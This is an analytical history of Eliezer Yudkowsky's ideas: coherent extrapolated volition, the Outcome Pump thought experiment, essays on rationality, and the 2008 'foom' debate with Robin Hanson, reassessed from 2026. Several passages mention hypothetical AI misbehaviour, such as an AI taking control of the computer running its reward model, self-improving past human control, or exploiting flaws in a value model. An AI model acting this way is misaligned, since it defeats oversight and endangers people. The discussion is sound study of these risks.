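By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who also studies risks from AI, argued that year in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* that people should give this estimate no more weight than those of others who had thought hard about the subject. He pointed to two clear misses among Yudkowsky's early forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he had expected his team's AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or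 2010. Garfinkel added that when Yudkowsky wrote about his early mistakes, he explained why he had been slow to worry about AI but not why he had been so confident in his forecasts.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for anyone who does pioneering work. Another commenter noted that both clear misses came from the same very early stage of Yudkowsky's career. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not supported his main conclusion well enough, but he still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

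Yudkowsky had faced a similar challenge in 2008, when a reader asked how much his failures had shaken his confidence in his current thinking. He answered that they had drastically raised the standard an AI idea had to meet before he would rely on it, and had so far kept him from writing code. He added that it was easy to sound confident or doubtful. His answer is a good one about designs, but it doesn't settle Garfinkel's complaint, because a person can be very strict about what to build and still be too sure about what will happen.

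### Fred and the two boxes

Even someone who knew how to build a safe AI would have to decide what it should want, which was the subject of *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Yudkowsky thought this decision was easier than finding a way to specify any goal at all without accidentally wiping out humanity.

Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and knows that it is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called A Fred's *decision* and B his *volition*, because Fred would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B is not really helping Fred by handing him box A.

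Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity, and to more than simple facts. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, insofar as their wishes would then agree. The condition about the people they wish they were matters if, for example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve hurts others and has to be stopped, but he really just hates Steve, and he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he had less hatred, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would not count it as part of Fred's volition.

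He proposed three rough measures of how far to trust such a result:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You would not want the banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. It is short if you would readily agree, and long if you would find the result incomprehensible.

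The AI would act where many people's volitions strongly agreed, and more cautiously as spread, muddle and distance increased. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. If people's volitions were too chaotic to work out, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

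Yudkowsky offered CEV only as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for determining what people would want in its place. The answer might be a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no AI at all. The programmers would only have to get enough right for the procedure to find and correct their mistakes. Two days after he wrote the essay, he saw that its rules about agreement could get in the way, because people who have to compromise on every change will find it very hard to agree to stop compromising. He left the old rules in the text and added a note that they might belong to a later stage.

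He also wanted nobody to have a reason to fight over the AI. To test this, he imagined al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't. The best they could do is tell him to work out what he would want if he were wiser, and to include everyone in the world. They should therefore follow the same advice themselves. But this argument only persuades people who think they might be badly wrong, since someone with no such doubts would still rather build an AI that served his own cause. Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether even the cautious projects would find that they had nothing to fight over.

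### Objections to CEV

Yudkowsky accepted that people might go on disagreeing however much they learned. In that case, he said, the AI must report that humanity does not want anything in the relevant sense. It could first try extrapolating further, or in a different order, but it should give up after a small search. He expected more agreement than current quarrels suggest, partly because many quarrels rest on mistakes of fact. He also extended his 2001 argument about selfishness to hatred, which he thought would cancel out while love added up. His example was that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, but Gandhi loved everyone. Hatred does cancel out between enemies who hate each other equally, but it adds up if most people hate the same small group.

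Yudkowsky himself considered a case like this, in which 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them. Christian Rovner, who had sent in questions about the essay, was uncomfortable that nothing ruled this out. Yudkowsky refused to write in a list of rights. He thought an AI could learn which rights are inalienable only by asking people, and if he wrote down ten himself, he expected to get at least three wrong. As a safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could approve it or switch the AI off, but not change it.

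The programmers would still be choosing whose wishes count, as Yudkowsky acknowledged: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would start with all living humans and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, who would have no say in the matter. He also rejected a separate wish for each person. A collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but separate individuals would have no way to redesign the whole arrangement. Also, a six-month-old baby's volition might not include growing into a human adult. These reasons are sensible, but they rest on moral judgements.

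Nobody knows how to do the calculation, either. In principle, the AI would model every mind, give it new knowledge, let it grow for about fifty years, and see what it came to want. Yudkowsky replied that rough answers about humanity as a whole might be enough. The AI could be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would support some measure without being able to predict any one person's view. A more troubling possibility is that a detailed enough model of a person would itself be a person. He wanted to avoid creating such models, but admitted that avoiding them might bias the results or keep the process from starting.

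In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly mentioned CEV as a predecessor to their own proposals or a contrast to them. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticises it for assuming that a true set of values lies beneath people's disagreements and can be discovered. That is a little unfair to the 2004 essay, in which Yudkowsky allowed that there might be nothing coherent to find and denied that a CEV would have any moral authority. But he did want people's extrapolated wishes to override their actual ones where the extrapolated wishes agreed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint, and aims at a messier mixture of goals pursued by many actors.

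*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) shares Yudkowsky's preference for idealised wishes, but objects that CEV is no use until someone has solved the whole problem of extrapolation. It proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. An AI held to this minimum could not deceive people even if an idealised humanity would approve. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more broadly that human values do not provide a unique, unchanging target. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that CEV was far too complex for a first attempt.

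### The essays on reasoning

From 2003 Yudkowsky also wrote essays to help people reason better. The best known, "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem", opens with the question of how likely a forty-year-old woman is to have breast cancer if she tests positive at a routine screening. In the problem, 1% of women her age who are screened have breast cancer, and the test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who do not.

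Among 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So only 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results have cancer, or 7.8%. Yudkowsky reported that most doctors put the figure between 70% and 80%. They confuse the chance that a woman with cancer will test positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. He had applied the same arithmetic to programmers' objections in *Creating Friendly AI*.

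"A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" (2005) applied this way of thinking to scientific theories. A theory that could explain any result has to spread its probability thinly over every possible result, so it gains very little when any one occurs. A bolder theory has much more to gain if it is right and to lose if it is wrong.

### Two chapters on global risk

Yudkowsky drafted two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2006. One was on AI. The other, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", reviews psychological experiments that suggest people will misjudge such dangers. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If concern grows this slowly with the number of lives at stake, people may not feel that the death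 of everyone is much worse than an ordinary disaster.

Other experiments found that adding details can make a story seem more likely, even though every extra detail makes it less likely. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States. A second group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason, and gave a lower figure. The same error can affect how people judge detailed stories of doom or of safety, including the step-by-step future in Yudkowsky's own *Plan to Singularity*. He cautioned readers not to use the list of biases to dismiss claims they disliked, since almost any uncomfortable idea will resemble some known error.

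In the AI chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", he warned that the greatest danger of AI was that people would decide too early that they understood it. He now built the argument on optimization processes. Human minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, he argued, so nobody can predict what an AI will want by imagining themselves in its place. He also distinguished two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, the builders give the AI the goal they chose, but the goal is bad. In a technical failure, such as the smiling faces, the AI does not do what they thought they had designed it to do.

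To show how suddenly an AI might improve, he compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 more, but keeps growing if the average is 1.0006. He argued that a small change could similarly determine whether an AI's improvements fizzle out or build on each other, and that years of slow research would not mean the AI itself would be slow. The comparison shows that such a threshold is possible, but gives no reason to think that AI has one.

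Yudkowsky also sorted strategies by whether they need the cooperation of everyone, a majority, or only a small group with enough talent and money. He distrusted any plan that required everyone, because humanity had never managed unanimous cooperation, and he preferred plans that a small group could carry out. His own strategy had relied on a small group since 2000, when he gave up on an AI industry in favour of a private research team.

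He presented these arguments to a wider audience at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford in May 2006. At the next one, in San Francisco in 2007, he distinguished three ideas that people called "the Singularity": accelerating technological change, a point beyond which nobody can predict the future, and an intelligence explosion.

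## 2006 to early 2009: the Overcoming Bias posts and the debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, helped launch the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. An announcement from that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), lists Yudkowsky among the first contributors. The blog was about bringing beliefs closer to reality despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. According to the blog's *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts.

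Blogging suited Yudkowsky because he wrote papers very slowly. In *Why I'm Blooking* (September 2007), he explained that a paper took him four months of full-time work because he kept rereading and adjusting what he had written, though he could write emails almost as fast as he typed. So in August 2007 he set himself a goal of one post a day, as raw material for a book. In *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the daily posts from August 2007 to May 2009 and puts the blog's readership at about a quarter of a million page views a month. He then moved his posts to a new community blog, Less Wrong. People now call the linked series of posts the Sequences.

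Most of the posts are about human reasoning, not AI. Yudkowsky had spent years trying, with little success, to interest people in the dangers of AI. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, he recalled that he finally threw up his hands and took on the job of "creating rationalists". He thought it took more rationality than usual to see why his cause mattered. He had also made many of the errors he warned readers against.

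### Lessons from his own mistakes

Yudkowsky's 2007 posts compare a belief to a map, which is useful only if it matches the territory. In "Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)", he asked readers to check what each belief led them to expect. A reader of *Why I'm Blooking* wrote that he used to think he understood gravity because he knew it was the curvature of space-time. He then noticed that he couldn't do the mathematics, so the phrase predicted nothing for him, and he bought a textbook.

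Yudkowsky called this kind of phrase a "mysterious answer". In one of his examples, a teacher shows students a metal plate next to a radiator. The side near the radiator is cooler because the teacher has just turned the plate around, but some students suggest heat conduction. They would have given the same answer if the near side had been warmer. Yudkowsky thought people who said intelligence "emerges" from a complex system were doing the same thing. In "My Wild and Reckless Youth", he recalled making a similar mistake himself when he predicted that neurologists would find neurons exploiting quantum gravity. His theory was testable, as a scientific theory should be, but it left the mystery it was supposed to explain just as mysterious.

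In early 2008 Yudkowsky wrote about disputes over words. In one example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One means vibrations in the air and the other means the experience of hearing, so they agree about everything that happens in the forest. Yudkowsky advised people to stop using the disputed word and describe what they mean. His 1997 argument for building superintelligence would have failed this test, because he had no other way to say what he meant by "right" or "meaning".

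Yudkowsky's series on reductionism, from the spring of 2008, is about people who mistake features of their own thinking for features of the world. Its main exercise asked readers to explain why people feel they have free will by looking at how a brain makes decisions. A person who is choosing imagines several actions and treats each as possible until the comparison is finished. Physics may determine the result, but it does so through that comparison, so the person still makes the choice. Yudkowsky had earlier treated "should" as a force in the world that would bind any sufficiently intelligent mind. In the summer of 2008 he argued instead that "right" refers to a fixed standard rooted in human values. On this view, a pill that made you want to murder people would not make murder right, and an AI could understand the standard perfectly without caring about it.

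### Many worlds

Between April and June 2008, Yudkowsky used quantum physics as a long exercise in choosing between theories. The Schrödinger equation allows a particle to be in a combination of states, such as here and there. If the equation also applies to the person who measures the particle, measurement produces a combination of a person who saw it here and a person who saw it there. Many textbooks add a rule that measurement makes all but one of these outcomes disappear.

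Yudkowsky argued that physics does not need the extra rule. Once the two versions of the person differ in enough particles, they effectively stop influencing each other, so each version sees a single result, as people do. He therefore accepted the many-worlds interpretation, in which every result happens. He did not count the number of worlds against the theory, because he judged a theory's simplicity by the length of its laws, not by how much exists according to them. Physicists could keep the extra rule for decades because no practical experiment gave evidence against it, so he thought that following the usual scientific method was not enough. Someone designing a superintelligence might not get the chance to learn from a failed experiment.

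The physicist Adrian Kent had argued in a 1990 paper, "Against Many-Worlds Interpretations", that nobody had found a plausible set of axioms from which the theory would describe known physics. Probability is a particular difficulty. If a measurement gives one result 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, both happen according to many worlds, so it isn't obvious what the 90% is a probability of. Counting the two results would suggest 50% each. Yudkowsky acknowledged he did not know where the correct probabilities came from. Some physicists and philosophers have tried to derive them from principles of rational choice, but others dispute the derivations. If many worlds needs an extra rule for probabilities, it is less clearly the simpler theory than Yudkowsky said.

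### Newcomb's problem

In January 2008 Yudkowsky discussed a puzzle about a being that is extremely good at predicting people's choices. It offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and you can take both or only the closed one. The closed box contains $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Many philosophers would take both, because the money is already in place and the two boxes together always contain $1,000 more than the closed box alone. But if the predictions are 99% accurate, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

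Yudkowsky's rule was that rational agents should win. If a theory of rational choice reliably leaves people poorer, he thought, they should look for a better theory. Defenders of taking both boxes reply that the being is just rewarding irrationality. The puzzle mattered to him partly because an AI that could rewrite itself and expected to face such predictions would have a reason to abandon the theory that recommends taking both boxes.

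### The Outcome Pump

People who heard about Friendly AI often suggested a simple goal for it, such as making everyone happy. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018) explains that Yudkowsky wrote several earlier series, including one on evolution, to prepare readers for his answer. One of his examples was a group of biologists who expected selection for small populations to produce animals that held back from breeding. When an experimenter imposed this kind of selection on beetles, the beetles ate each other's young. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen themselves.

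In November 2007, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* made the same point with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device with no mind. It contains a small time machine that can reset time until a chosen outcome occurs, or make some outcomes more likely by giving them a lower chance of a reset. If the device resets time with 99% probability when a coin lands heads and 1% probability when the coin lands tails, the odds of seeing tails are 99 to 1.

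Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and can't go in. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so you give it her photograph and make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air and far from the building, which meets the condition you set.

The Pump has an emergency button for this sort of disaster, and it strongly avoids any future in which you press it. But it can still produce an outcome you would regret if something stops you from pressing the button. In this case, a burning beam falls on you before you can reach it.

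So you try again and forbid explosions. This time your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could write a much longer wish that also rules out the walls crumbling so completely that the building has no boundary, and someone waiting for the fire to end before carrying out her body. But each clause blocks only a route you have already imagined. You object to the explosion because it would kill your mother, but the clause against explosions leaves out that reason, so it doesn't rule out the fall. To cover everything this way, you would have to record your verdict on every possible course of events.

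Asking for your mother to survive is better, but she could survive with terrible burns, or alone on a desert island. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky also asked about the life of a convicted murderer, every copy of a piece by Bach, and a mother who had only eighteen months to live. Different cases involve different values, and nobody can tell in advance which ones the Pump's solution will affect. He concluded, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A device that shared all your values would not need a wish, because it would already be trying to do what you would want.

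Whether the building explodes also depends on how strongly the Pump favours some outcomes over others. Suppose that, without the Pump, firefighters have a 10% chance of rescuing your mother and the building has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding. If you only ask for her to be outside, a rescue is 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. But if the Pump favours the greater distance by a factor of a billion, the explosion becomes 10,000 times as likely as the rescue. A gentler wish is therefore much safer than the story suggests, but it is still not safe, because a fatal fall from a window also puts her outside. It also helps little when every good outcome was very unlikely to begin with.

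### What a good future would contain

If human values are this complicated, a good future has to contain many different things. Yudkowsky discussed what such a future might contain in the Fun Theory posts of December 2008 and January 2009. In "Value is Fragile", he argued that losing even one important value could ruin the future. For example, an AI that had every human value except the desire for novelty might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

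He also doubted that people would enjoy a world in which machines did everything important. His example was the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's novels, where superintelligent Minds run society and leave humans little to do that matters. He wanted people to keep facing real challenges and making decisions that affected their own lives. In "Serious Stories", described in LessWrong's *2009 articles summaries*, he recalled that he had once assumed nobody could write a story about a successful Singularity, because nobody in it would be in pain. He now found it alarming that such a future might contain no stories worth telling.

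In these posts Yudkowsky gave a reason for caution that his early writings had lacked. In 1998 he had asked whether it would be so terrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater. By 2009 he thought that a mind without human values, however intelligent, would probably produce a future with almost nothing worthwhile in it.

### Understanding values and caring about them

Large language models later changed the argument about wishes. In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could judge outcomes about as well as most people. If you asked it whether blowing up a building was a good way to rescue someone, it would answer no. Barnett concluded that people now had a usable way to specify human values, which Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected to be very hard, so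 they should be less pessimistic. He did not claim that Yudkowsky had predicted AI would never understand those values.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting it. The post, whose central example is not an AI, was about how much an AI's goals have to include. He had not argued that a superintelligence would fail to understand or predict human values.

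Yudkowsky describes his earlier claim correctly. The Pump understands nothing, and his earlier argument about smiling faces did not depend on a failure of understanding either. But Barnett's point weakens one part of the post, because nobody has to write a separate clause for every disaster if a model trained on human writing can recognise most of them.

This does not make a wish safe, though. A powerful AI that searched for outcomes the model rated highly might find some that the model overrates. An AI rewarded for high ratings might also take control of the computer that the model runs on. Developers train language models to act on human values as well as describe them, but the results are imperfect. The main question Barnett's evidence leaves open is how well that training would work in a much more capable system.

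### Hanson's case from economic history

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether AI would "go foom", meaning that one system would improve itself so fast that it overpowered everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Both men thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should work on making it friendly. But Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-built AI would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful, and he thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

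Hanson relied on the history of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he estimated how long each type of economy took to double in size:

| Economy | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | about 900 years |
| Industry | about 15 years |
| The next era, if the pattern continues | a week to a month |

Hanson calculated that growth had become about 250 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast again with industry. Speeding up today's growth by the same factors would give a doubling time of between three weeks and three months, which is somewhat slower than he forecast. He expected this rapid change to come from many firms at once, probably after people learned to copy human brains into computers and could produce skilled workers as cheaply as machines.

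In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson argued that with each new way of growing, the first group to adopt it had gained less of an advantage, partly because information now spreads more easily and economies depend more on each other. For instance, Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not get far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed the public the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but his team lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson thought that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community.

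### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky did not trust Hanson's trend to continue if its causes changed. He admitted that he had once extrapolated Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when computers would match the brain. But human engineers produce that trend, he argued, and minds thinking a million times as fast would surely not keep to the same schedule. He was willing to predict that progress would speed up, but not by how much.

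Human brains stayed much the same while people invented farming, writing and science. Yudkowsky thought that an AI, however, could redesign the part of itself that does the inventing. He again expected a threshold above which its improvements would build on each other.

Yudkowsky answered the objection that improvements might become too difficult by arguing that natural selection had produced human intelligence from that of earlier apes without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is a better argument than assuming that each improvement takes the same effort, but it is about how hard it was for evolution to improve brains, and an AI redesigning itself might run into very different obstacles.

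Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested, whereas his own ideas came from decades of research on growth. Yudkowsky treated writing and science as special because they had improved how people think. Hanson's figures showed jumps in the basic growth rate with farming and industry, and he counted writing among the inventions that had not changed it. Yudkowsky replied that using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI almost assumed Hanson's conclusion. Hanson's pattern rests on very few cases, and he gave it a 25% to 50% chance of breaking down.

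### From faster minds to stronger feedback

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky tried to explain what kind of feedback he meant. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the payments. This person's income rises only once, to $100,500. For it to keep growing, the person has to keep reinvesting the payments. With $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest, reinvesting 80% of the payments makes the investment grow by 4% every year.

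Yudkowsky suggested testing for strong feedback by adding a large amount to what a process has produced so far and seeing how much faster it goes. A commenter had said that progress in chips was feeding on itself because chip designers already used computers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time only from about eighteen months to seventeen. Another commenter objected that nobody could design modern chips on old computers, and Yudkowsky accepted that someone who worked at Intel might correct him.

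The feedback would be much stronger if the engineers were programs running on the chips. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay had made the same kind of calculation, also with a first doubling of eighteen months, but he now used it only as an illustration and said it was not a realistic forecast. He allowed for physical limits and for periods when research got stuck. If the engineers were thinking 256 times as fast as people and made no progress for ten years of their own time, the delay would last two weeks of calendar time. He still had to assume that their robots and sensors sped up too.

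He also said that the example left out the most interesting part, because its engineers became faster but not smarter. He thought that a chimpanzee with a hundred years to work on a problem would not do what a person could do in 95. Hanson replied that the model was extremely stark and lacked features that even the simplest economic models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off, and that feedback with poor enough returns could even slow growth.

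Yudkowsky listed his conclusions in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected a foom to be fast but said his main argument would still hold if it took two years. He thought the default result would be an unFriendly AI whose values changed by accident during its early improvements and then became permanent. He hoped that a careful team would build an AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes. Hanson answered that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that took over the world as an act of war, however well its makers meant. Yudkowsky thought this unfair to a plan that deliberately kept its makers' values out of the AI.

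### The debate in 2026

So far, the race to build AI looks more like the one Hanson expected, with several laboratories within months of each other. But neither man foresaw how AI would develop. Hanson expected copies of human brains to come first. Yudkowsky expected deep insights to matter most. He also thought a well-designed AI could learn from fairly little data, but today's leading systems need enormous data centres and vast amounts of text.

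Yudkowsky expected a foom only after an AI passed a threshold, so a close race before that point does not rule one out. In a later discussion, he wrote that he expected the economy to grow by about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Ordinary growth is therefore no evidence against his view, but this also makes the view hard to test before it is too late.

How fast a foom would have to be depends on the gap between laboratories. If a foom took a week, a rival a few months behind would have no chance to respond, but if it took two years, the rival could pass the same threshold while the leader still had most of the way to go. Yudkowsky's claim that a two-year foom would be enough therefore looks weaker now, unless the leader could use a short head start to stop everyone else.

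The feedback he described has become more plausible. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so a better model speeds up work on the next one. But the work that AI cannot speed up limits the effect. If that work makes up a fifth of the time a project takes, even infinitely fast AI can make the project at most five times as fast.
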